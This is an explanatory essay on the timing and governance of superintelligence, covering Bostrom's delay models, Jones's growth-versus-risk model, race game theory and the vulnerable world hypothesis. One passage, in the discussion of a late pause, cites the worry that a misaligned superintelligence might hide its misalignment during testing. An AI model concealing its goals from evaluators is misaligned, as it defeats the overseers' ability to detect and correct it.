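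This assumes that value adds up across people, that a good life counts about equally whenever somebody lives it, and that waiting is itself safe. Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, dropped the last assumption. Humanity faces other dangers while it waits, and a successful superintelligence might remove them, so waiting makes sense only while safety improves faster than the other dangers accumulate. Suppose, for illustration, that those dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year and that launching has a 20% chance. A year's delay then has to cut the launch risk by about 0.08 percentage points, which is still very little but 800,000 times as much as before. Binder was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

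### Counting people now alive

Someone who cares only about existing people has to weigh the risk that those people die of old age against the risk that a catastrophe kills them all. Bostrom (2026) tried to calculate this balance in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a radical change in medicine, everyone now alive will eventually die too.

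His simplest model allows two choices, launching now or never. He supposes that the average person has 40 years left. After a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97%.

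The 97% comes almost entirely from the 1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

Nobody has to choose between now and never, though, so Bostrom adds the option of waiting while researchers make the technology safer. Let *p*<sub>0</sub> be the risk of launching today and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40, or 2.5%) and *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate after it (1/1,400). The wait that gives existing people the most expected years of life is

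*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*<sub>0</sub>(*m*<sub>0</sub> + *r*) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) ],

or zero if that comes out negative. With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, it is about eight months. These are some of the other results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
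| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When the risk from superintelligent AI is high, it makes sense to wait longest if safety work is making slow but real progress. Waiting is pointless if that work achieves nothing, and a short wait is enough if it moves very fast.

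Other assumptions about what people value can change the eight-month wait considerably. If people care 3% less about each year further into the future, the best wait becomes 2.6 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, they should launch at once. If, in addition, extra years are worth less to someone who already has many, the best wait is 1.1 years.

Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a steady rate. Researchers can only study weaker predecessors until AGI exists, when they can test the real system and use it to help with the work. In one scenario, AGI takes five years to arrive, and the risk falls by 5% a year during that time. After AGI arrives, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for the next year, and much more slowly after that. The best pause after AGI arrives is about nine months if the initial risk was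 20%, and 1.3 years if it was 50%. Bostrom's slogan for reaching AGI quickly and then pausing is "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The case for a late pause therefore depends on the burst of progress he assumes. People plausibly learn most from the real system, but Haggstrom points out in *Full speed ahead!*, replying to a podcast remark by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, that a misaligned superintelligence might hide its misalignment. Late tests would then be much less informative than they looked.

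Bostrom also models imperfect tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. In one scenario, testing brings the average launch forward by about two years, at a slightly higher risk. In another, it delays the launch by nearly two years and cuts the risk from 20.2% to 17.3%. A launch date fixed in advance can't be adjusted to test results, so a rule for when to launch is better.

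The best time to launch superintelligence also differs from person to person. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch. Giving extra weight to the worst-off shortens the optimal delay. But Bostrom and colleagues noted in their earlier paper that an old person who cares little about distant years might want to postpone superintelligence until they were close to death.

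Haggstrom, who counts Bostrom among his main influences, finds these conclusions reckless. He objects that the calculation leaves out future generations and that most people alive today don't want what it assumes they want. He expects that if they were asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, they would be baffled by the question rather than answer 20%. Nobody has asked them, and he thinks developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence.

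In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he was setting future generations aside and that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. When a commenter on LessWrong worried that people would still quote the paper as a general case for acceleration, he replied that he wouldn't defend the paper's view as the correct one, but that it might be part of a more plausible mixture of views. These caveats address the complaint about future generations reasonably well. They do less to address the complaint about consent, which no change to the numbers can fix. Bostrom's comparison to surgery makes that problem more obvious, since a surgeon normally needs the patient's permission.

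### Economic growth against existential risk

The results of Bostrom's model depend mostly on longer life. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by the economist Charles Jones (2023), starts with wealth instead. In its first model, running advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. In this model, people should keep running it until a year of life is worth 10% ÷ 1% = 10 times a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000 per person, so the ratio today is about 6, below that threshold.

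The ratio rises as people get richer, because extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose by dying. How fast it rises depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, the ratio reaches 10 only when consumption is e<sup>4</sup> ≈ 55 times higher. That takes 40 years, and the total risk of extinction is 1 − e<sup>−0.4</sup> ≈ 33%. If well-being instead approaches a ceiling along a standard curve, people should stop after 4.5 years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% risk.

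If the yearly risk is 2%, the target ratio falls to 5. The ratio is already 6, so they should never start. Jones calls both yearly risk figures "completely made up", and nobody can measure the risk well enough to say which figure is closer to the truth.

His second model has a single risk of extinction, at the moment people adopt the technology. With 10% growth and the same ceiling on well-being, they should accept a risk of at most 4.9%. Even immediate infinite consumption raises this limit only to 7.1%. But if AI also halves the yearly death rate, from 1% to 0.5%, the limit under 10% growth rises to 29%. Extra consumption soon adds little to well-being, while extra years of life can be weighed directly against the years lost to extinction. So a person who doubts that superintelligence would quickly lengthen lives has little reason to accept a large risk for the sake of growth.

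Jones also tried giving more weight to the future. In the infinite-consumption case with the lower death rate, the acceptable risk rose from about 30% to 91%. This seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste* because the model offers only AI now or no AI ever, so refusing it denies longer lives to every later generation. If people can have the same technology later and more safely, the argument for taking a 91% risk no longer holds. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while safety work can still lower the risk. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024) added pauses to the model, and corrected code from August 2025 shows that a pause is worthwhile for some parameter values.

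### A worked example (author's arithmetic)

At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, which is roughly 0.8% of the world's population. Suppose that superintelligence would have saved all of them, and that launching it today has a 20% chance of killing everyone. Waiting a year loses 0.8% of people. But they had only an 80% chance of surviving the launch, so the expected loss is

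0.8% × 0.80 = 0.64%.

A one-year delay is therefore worthwhile for existing people if it cuts the risk by more than about 0.64 percentage points. If safety work reduces the risk by a tenth each year, the delay cuts it by 2 points, about three times the threshold. If safety work reduces the risk by only a hundredth each year, the delay cuts it by 0.2 points, and launching without the delay is better for them.

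With Bostrom's death rate of 2.5%, the loss becomes 2.5% × 0.80 = 2%. Even the faster safety work only roughly offsets it, which is why his formula gives a wait of just eight months. He gets 2.5% by spreading deaths evenly over an average of 40 remaining years. But most people die in old age, so far fewer will die next year than that rate implies. With a death rate of 0.8%, his formula gives a best wait of about 11 years.

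Eleven years is probably somewhat too long, because people alive today would age during the delay and their death rate would rise. But eight months looks much too short, even for someone who cares only about existing people and accepts everything else in the model. Bostrom advised forum readers not to fixate on the specific numbers, and this is a good reason to follow that advice.

### Does a pause yield safety?

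All of these calculations assume that the risk falls while people wait. Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire, and several would stop the risk from falling or make it rise.

The time gained by a pause may be wasted. If the pause comes too early, researchers won't yet have the systems they most need to study. Badly designed rules may also fill their time with paperwork that doesn't reduce the risk. In the worked example, a wasted year means the loss of 0.64% of existing people for no gain. Someone who counts future generations will mind much less, because by their measure a wasted year loses almost nothing unless other dangers are high. Either way, the risk of wasting time matters more to how to pause than to whether to pause. A pause late in development, with people and computing power set aside for safety work, is much less likely to be wasted.

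It is harder to dismiss the worry that a pause hands the lead to less careful developers, because that would raise the risk of extinction itself. Suppose a careful developer's launch has a 20% risk and a careless rival's has 40%. The careful developer waits a year and gets its own risk down to 18%, but the rival now has a 10% chance of launching first. The overall risk is

0.9 × 18% + 0.1 × 40% = 20.2%,

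slightly worse than if the careful developer had never waited.

How likely a pause is to do harm depends on who pauses. Bostrom thinks a leading developer that uses some of its lead for precautions does relatively little harm, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. But leads today are a few months at most, so this pause would be short. A government moratorium can last longer, though an exemption for national security might move the work into secret military projects. An international ban would also stop rivals, if they joined and didn't cheat. Bostrom also suggests a more modest plan in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed time and perhaps let inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

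If a pause stops training runs while chips and algorithms keep improving, developers may make a sudden jump when it ends, leaving people less time to learn from weaker systems. On estimates by Genewein and colleagues, a given budget buys about 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 times as much effective compute each year, which amounts to a factor of about 2 after six months and 20 after two years. The danger is therefore serious for a long pause that stops only training runs, and much smaller for a short one. In the extreme case, a pause lasts until dangerous models can run on ordinary home computers, where nobody can control them.

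A pause might also never end. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who keeps putting off going in for another minute. The people in charge will usually be neither very old nor very sick, so each new group may have its own reasons to wait. Competition would probably prevent this today, but a single international body with broad powers could go on postponing indefinitely. Giving up superintelligence for good could be an existential catastrophe, because humanity might never reach its potential. So even someone who would accept a 10-million-year delay has reason to want the conditions for ending a pause agreed before it starts.

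## Why might developers race when racing endangers them all?

Every developer could believe that waiting a year would make superintelligence safer and still refuse to wait, because a rival might use that year to finish first. In a 2017 talk, Dafoe described a conjecture that aligning an AI isn't especially hard if a team has enough time to test the finished system, but is almost impossible otherwise. Bostrom and colleagues expected hurried teams to spend less on safety research, accept fewer delays for testing, and avoid control methods that make the AI slower or weaker.

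### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) presents the model that much of the later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Once a team has won, the other teams' precautions make no difference to the outcome.

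A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* is *enmity*. A team with zero enmity doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the laggard. If it gives up, the leader's AI works with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the laggard. So the laggard gives up when

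*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the laggard to try to overtake it. It therefore sets its safety level at its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. To win, the laggard would have to cut its safety to 0.2, for a payoff of 0.2, which is the same as it gets by giving up (0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2). If the leader raised its safety to 0.5, the laggard could get 0.3 by overtaking it and only 0.25 by giving up. The laggard never wins this race, but the leader gives up most of its safety to deter it from trying.

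Doubling the lead or halving the enmity would double the leader's safety to 0.8. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the average risk when chance decides how capable each team is. If capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
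|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These risks come from an example and aren't forecasts. They are so high partly because the example assumes that dropping all precautions helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. If capability could vary three times as much, two teams with an enmity of 1 would face a 30% risk when they know everything and a 15% risk when each knows only its own capability.

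More enmity between teams increases the risk, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. Then only weak teams take chances, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With an enmity of 0.5, however, five teams are safer than two only once the risk is already down to about 5%.

More surprisingly, openness between rivals may make them less safe. If two teams know they are almost level, each can tell that even a small cut in precautions would decide the race. A team that doesn't know where anyone stands, itself included, can't tell whether such a cut would change who wins.

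Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that openness can also help, because a team that learns it is far behind may give up. In their model, making everyone's capabilities public is usually safer than leaving each side to know only its own. The exception is a very decisive race, in which a slight lead makes victory much more likely. *Racing to the Precipice* models the most decisive case, in which the highest score always wins. A race to superintelligence might well be that decisive if an intelligence explosion makes a lead of weeks permanent. If the second-best system is nearly as useful as the best, openness about capabilities looks much safer.

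### Two governments choose whether to race

A government may also have a simpler choice of whether to race at all. Suppose two governments want a prize worth 1, and each would lose 1 in a catastrophe. If neither races, they develop the technology safely and split the prize, getting 0.5 each. If only one races and avoids catastrophe, it takes the whole prize and the other gets nothing. If both race, each has an even chance of winning.

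Let the risk of catastrophe be 20% if one races and 30% if both do. Then

racing alone gives 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6,

holding back alone gives 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 1 = −0.2,

and both racing gives each 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.05.

With risks of 30% and 40%, the same three calculations give 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, −0.3, and 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.1.

| Risk if one races / both race | Both hold back | Only I race | Both race | Only I hold back |
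|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% / 30% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.05 | −0.2 |
| 30% / 40% | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

In the first row, a government does better by racing whether the other holds back (0.6 against 0.5) or races (0.05 against −0.2). Both therefore race and get 0.05, when they could have had 0.5 by both holding back, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. In the second row, a government does better by holding back if the other holds back (0.5 against 0.4), but by racing if the other races (−0.1 against −0.3). This is an assurance game, in which mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable.

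The switch comes when the risk from a lone racer reaches 25%. Nobody can measure that risk to within five percentage points, so it would be hard to say which game two real governments were playing even if everything else in the example were right. The governments may also disagree about the risk. Suppose one believes the first row and the other believes the second. The first government is more optimistic and will race whatever the other does. The second would prefer mutual restraint, but it races too because it knows the first will.

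Even if both governments believe the second row, each should hold back only if it is fairly sure that the other will too. Holding back leaves a government 0.1 better off if the other also holds back and 0.2 worse off if the other races, so it needs to be more than two-thirds sure. If a catastrophe were twice as bad, the possible gain would be 0.4 and the possible loss 0.1, and a government would need to be only 20% sure. If a catastrophe were still a loss of 1 but a rival's safe victory were just as bad, the possible gain would be 0.1 and the possible loss 0.6, and a government would need to be 86% sure.

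### When is mutual restraint stable?

An online essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, uses a similar calculation, except that nobody gets anything if both sides hold back. If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, restraint becomes stable at a risk of 50%. The threshold falls to 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The essay correctly points out that these thresholds don't depend on how bad it would be to lose to the other side, but a government that dreads losing needs more assurance before it will hold back, as the 86% shows. A commenter added that leaders might value winning far more than the essay assumes, because superintelligence could save them from dying of old age.

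Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, put the benefit of coming second into the calculation. Let *A* be the value of getting AGI first and *B* the value of getting it second. Let *x* be the chance that a country developing at a normal pace still beats one that accelerates. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from one half to 1 − *x*, so it gains

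(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

If the gain from racing is more than the shared cost *c* of reckless development, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, mutual restraint is stable. With *A* = 10, *B* = 4 and *x* = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. If the winner shared enough to raise *B* to 7, the gain would be only 0.6. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the winner would completely dominate the losers. If they are right, *A* − *B* would also be smaller. So the prisoner's dilemma seems most likely where people expect the winner to take everything and keep it.

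That expectation is the usual argument for an American crash programme to build superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) tries to use it as an argument against one. If superintelligence could defeat any army and disable any nuclear deterrent, China and Russia would have reason to attack American data centres before the project succeeded. If its makers lost control of it, the United States would be in as much danger as anyone. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge would have overwhelming power over the rest of the country. The paper concludes that each side would rather hold back if the other did, an assurance game that it calls a trust dilemma.

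Most of this argument shows that a race would be terrible, but that is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. The situation is an assurance game only if racing *alone* is worse for the racer than mutual restraint. The danger of losing control supports this, because it remains even if the rival doesn't race. Concentration of power is a less reliable deterrent, because the president or general who would hold that power might see it as a benefit.

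Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a state that cares only about its survival should build superintelligence. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will, which it considers just as bad as losing control. It would therefore hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too. They argue that inspections could be "far from perfect" and still provide enough trust, since both sides have so much to lose. This is plausible if leaders fear catastrophe much more than defeat, but less so if they fear the two equally, as in this example.

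*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic. Everyone suffers in a catastrophe, whoever causes it, so the harm cancels out when each player compares racing with restraint, leaving only the fear that the other side will get there first. In the two-government example, this happens if the rival is going to race anyway and joining in leaves the risk at 30%. Racing is then better by 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, however bad the catastrophe would be. The model by Abraham and colleagues has the same feature, because one country's acceleration is enough to impose the full shared harm. Mutual acceleration is therefore always stable in their model, even when mutual restraint is too.

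But the danger doesn't cancel out of a government's decision if a second racer makes catastrophe more likely. *Racing to the Precipice* suggests that it would, because in its model a close rival forces the leader to cut precautions. The danger also matters when a government's rival is willing to hold back. So the cancellation helps explain why a race is hard to leave, but it doesn't show that one has to begin.

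### Leaders, laggards and time

Real rivals are rarely level. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one state be ahead of the other. A state that races runs a 15% risk of losing control if it wins, and a state that pauses to maximise safety runs none. Suppose the two are level, the winner takes everything, and technological uncertainty is low. Their formulas then give these results:

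| How bad losing control is, compared with the benefit of winning | What happens |
|---|---|
| Less than 1.6 times | both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 times | an assurance game |
| More than 8.9 times | each pauses, whatever the other does |

Now suppose that one state is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice. It will pause, even against a racing rival, if losing control is at least 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The laggard keeps racing until that ratio reaches 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses while the laggard races, and the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. In this situation, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion, a responsible leader can't get the laggard to pause simply by setting an example.

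They think leaders increasingly see losing control of AI as a serious danger, and cite opinion polls, expert statements and the new government AI safety institutes. This is weak evidence that a moratorium is near, because founding an institute is a far smaller sacrifice for a government than giving up a possible military advantage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. The 15% figure comes from surveys of AI researchers, and the assumption that a pausing state runs no risk strongly favors pausing.

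Laggards may be more cautious than this. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) suggest a deal in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The deal doesn't need an outside authority to enforce it. When the rewards of being ahead are high, though, it can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is within a certain range.

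The incentives also depend on how far away AGI seems. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, each with some chance that AGI arrives and ends the game. Until then, countries earn ordinary returns from their AI. If steady development earns more than accelerating alone, restraint is easier to sustain while AGI seems far away and harder as it gets close. If acceleration earns more, as it may for a company selling the newest model, those returns become another reason to race. Countries can also threaten to accelerate permanently if the other side does so once. When AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, this threat can deter both from accelerating, provided that they earn more when both develop steadily than when both accelerate. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds dangers that accumulate as development continues, and finds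 that these too could create conditions for cooperation.

Nobody has tested these models on governments deciding whether to build superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman cite a study by Gruetzemacher and colleagues of games that simulate AI races. Such games can reveal moves that a modeller would miss, but the players face no real danger, so their choices are limited evidence of what a head of government would do.

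### Races to the bottom

Countries could race too. Bostrom and colleagues feared that they would compete to have the weakest protections for digital workers, and they could do the same with any other burdensome rule. If one country requires a year of safety tests and its neighbour doesn't, companies have a reason to move to the neighbour, and the first country has a reason to shorten its tests. The neighbour may then look for another rule to weaken.

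Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that this kind of competition explains why a famous prediction shows little sign of coming true. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes expected people to work 15 hours a week within about a hundred years. Output per hour has since risen about eightfold, but people still work roughly twice as long as he predicted. On Dasdan's account, a firm that turned its higher productivity into shorter hours would lose ground to firms that used it to produce more. He thinks AI developers are in the same position, and gives five conditions for what he calls a *structural tragedy*:

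1. Several parties decide independently.
2. Each can hold back or seek an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others.
3. Seeking an advantage pays better whatever the others do.
4. Everyone would be better off if all held back.
5. Nobody can effectively enforce an agreement.

Dasdan proves that under these conditions, the only stable outcome is one in which everyone seeks an advantage. The proof is sound, but its conclusion depends mostly on the third condition, which is what is in dispute about AI. In the two-government example, that condition holds when the risks are 20% and 30% but fails when they are 30% and 40%.

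He lists bank runs as a tragedy of this kind, but a depositor wants to withdraw only if others might. If nobody panics, everyone's money is safe. Bank runs are therefore an assurance game, and deposit insurance largely solved it by removing the reason to panic. An AI race with the same structure might also have a remedy.

Dasdan also claims that governing transformative AI is orders of magnitude harder than dealing with climate change or nuclear weapons. As evidence, he cites the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. But two countries already at war have far less reason to hold back than two at peace. His paper is a preliminary, single-author work written with help from AI systems, and the comparison with climate change needs much stronger support.

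His figures on working time suggest that competition doesn't always destroy costly protections. In industrialised countries, yearly working hours fell from over 3,000 in 1870 to about 1,800 in 2000, mostly before the 1970s. He cites research attributing most of the difference in hours between Europe and the United States to European labour regulation. So countries that trade with one another have kept quite different rules for decades. Rules on digital workers might be harder to keep, since a company could move software abroad much faster than a factory.

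A race to the bottom can even happen without anybody choosing to lower their standards. Suppose an industry has ten equally large companies. Nine are careful and grow by 10% a year, while one is careless and grows by 30%. After *t* years, the careless company's size compared with the other nine combined is

(1/9) × (1.3/1.1)<sup>*t*</sup>,

which reaches 1 after about 13 years. No company has changed its policy, but half of the industry is now careless. Bostrom and colleagues warned that evolutionary dynamics of this kind could take AI in directions nobody wants, and that avoiding them might be impossible without effective global coordination. Trust between the careful companies doesn't help here. Somebody has to limit the careless one, or make its carelessness less profitable.

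### Does talk of a race create one?

One objection to this way of thinking is that people partly create the race by talking about it, because the talk leads governments to expect one. In the assurance game with risks of 30% and 40%, a government that is 70% sure its rival will hold back should hold back too. If speeches about an unavoidable race lower its confidence to 60%, it should race, and its rival then has good reason to do the same.

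Some public statements about AI are themselves alarming to rival states. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman point out that when Americans call for lasting military superiority through AI, they give China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security. Each side can also cite the other's announcements as a reason not to stop. After prominent scientists called for a ban on superintelligence in October 2025, the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, replied that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba had just announced a plan to build it, with over $53 billion in investment. Roussel and colleagues describe this as a typical argument against a moratorium.

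Mistaken beliefs about a rival's strength can do similar damage. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a state that overestimates its rival may put too much effort into capability and too little into safety. They illustrate why such beliefs matter with the race for the first atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project began largely from fear of a German bomb, but Germany never came close to building one.

The strength of the objection depends on the game. In a prisoner's dilemma, calmer language helps only if it changes the payoffs, for instance by making leaders more afraid of a catastrophe or less hostile to each other. Some races are also real even if nobody calls them races. For example, two governments that are level, know it, and put the risk from a lone racer at 20% have reason to race.

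## Could a new technology be too dangerous for the world as it is governed now?

A race to superintelligence involves a few states and companies, which could try to negotiate a deal. Other technologies might be dangerous because almost anyone could use them, and that would be too many people to negotiate with. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom put both dangers into one framework and asked whether some invention might devastate any civilisation governed the way ours is. He had already connected the idea with AI in a set of slides (Bostrom, 2017), which listed a vulnerable world among the conditions that could lead to doom after AI is developed and gave conditional stabilisation as a property to aim for.

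### Easy nukes

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody knows whether the urn contains one, and people can't put a ball back after drawing it.

Bostrom thinks it was luck that nuclear weapons were a grey ball. After the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, it turned out that a bomb needs material that is very difficult and expensive to produce. If anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery, Szilard would want to keep this secret. But to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have to explain why, and each explanation would spread the idea further. A government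 that believed him might close every physics department, but the dismissed physicists would then try to guess the reason.

Sooner or later somebody would destroy a city, perhaps out of hatred, for extortion or just to see what happened. In Bostrom's optimistic version, governments might then confiscate all the glass and batteries they could find, raid homes, and execute anyone who kept the materials. In the pessimistic one, factions would fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody could build a bomb any more, and the idea would still be available to anyone who rebuilt.

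### What the hypothesis claims

Stated exactly, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves the *semi-anarchic default condition*. This is Bostrom's name for today's world order, which has three features:

1. *Limited preventive policing.* States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even when more than 99% of the population strongly opposes the act.
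2. *Limited global governance.* The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
3. *Diverse motivations.* Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few would act in ways that destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the *apocalyptic residual*.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world GDP of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. Today, 15% would be 1.2 billion people. As a share of world population, that is more than double the combined death toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu. World GDP fell by at most about 15% in the Great Depression and mostly recovered within a few years. Bostrom set the threshold below extinction because he wanted to know when the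 harm would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic changes in government. Someone who hates surveillance might still accept a lot of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

The hypothesis requires devastation to be extremely likely, so a single technology with a 5% chance of devastating civilisation wouldn't make it true. It also doesn't imply that civilisation will fall, since people could change how they govern the world before that happens. Bostrom regards its truth as an open question, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

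### Four types of vulnerability

| Type | How the devastation comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nukes |
| 2a | A few powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so | A nuclear first strike that the victim can't answer |
| 2b | A great many actors each gain by doing slight damage, which adds up | Global warming several times worse than ours |
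| 0 | People use a technology in good faith and it has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet |

The more destructive a technology is, the harder it can be to use and still create a Type 1 vulnerability. Suppose five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device in a year. Terrorism would become much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. If the same people could instead release a disease that killed billions, a single success anywhere would be enough to devastate civilisation, and Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably last only a few years.

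A Type 2a vulnerability can lead to catastrophe even if no one is unusually malicious. From the mid-1960s, submarines helped each superpower to strike back after a surprise attack, so neither could expect to gain much by attacking first. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, the side that struck first might have come through almost unharmed. Each government would then have feared that the other might strike first out of fear, and a crisis could have led to a war that neither wanted. In a Type 2b vulnerability, the harm comes from many actors, none of whom can do much damage alone. In Bostrom's hypothetical version of climate change, the planet warms by 15 or 20 degrees instead of 3 as ordinary people drive cars and heat their homes, just as they do now.

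Manhattan Project physicists faced a possible Type 0 case in 1942, when they worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated that it wouldn't, and they were right. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a hydrogen bomb test would yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15, and it was lucky that the mistake was in this calculation rather than the one about the atmosphere.

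Bostrom points out in a note that the race to superintelligence belongs under Type 2a. If a developer launched an unsafe AI for fear of losing its lead, the catastrophe would be an accident, but it would still count as a coordination failure. He illustrates this by changing the story about the atmosphere, so that physicists put the chance of igniting it at 1% and need another ten years to be sure. They would surely have liked to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would not wait. Type 0 covers only cases in which people would have gone ahead even if they were all cooperating. It would therefore include a case in which every developer wrongly believed that a superintelligence was safe, because even a perfect agreement between them would not help.

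The other two dangers that Bostrom and colleagues gave as reasons for stabilisation fit less neatly. A cheap device that can destroy humanity is clearly a Type 1 vulnerability, but the coordination failure is between states, since one state that doesn't police its own citizens leaves everyone else exposed. Competition to have the weakest protections for digital workers has the structure of Type 2b, with many countries each making things slightly worse. But it might never meet Bostrom's threshold for devastation, because it need not kill anyone and would probably raise GDP. Bostrom also mentions a version of the hypothesis about existential catastrophe, which fits the exploitation of digital minds much better because it doesn't depend on deaths or GDP.

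### Why lesser remedies leave gaps

Each type would have some remedies short of a new world order, and Bostrom checks whether any of them protects against black balls in general. The most obvious remedy, to stop inventing things, would end new ideas nearly everywhere, because he defines technology broadly enough to include scientific ideas and ways of organising people. He considers permanent stagnation an existential catastrophe in itself. Narrower limits are more sensible. For example, he would discourage research into a cheaper way of enriching uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power isn't worth making bombs easier to build. Such limits help only when somebody can recognise the danger in advance, and they only delay it if no good defence is possible.

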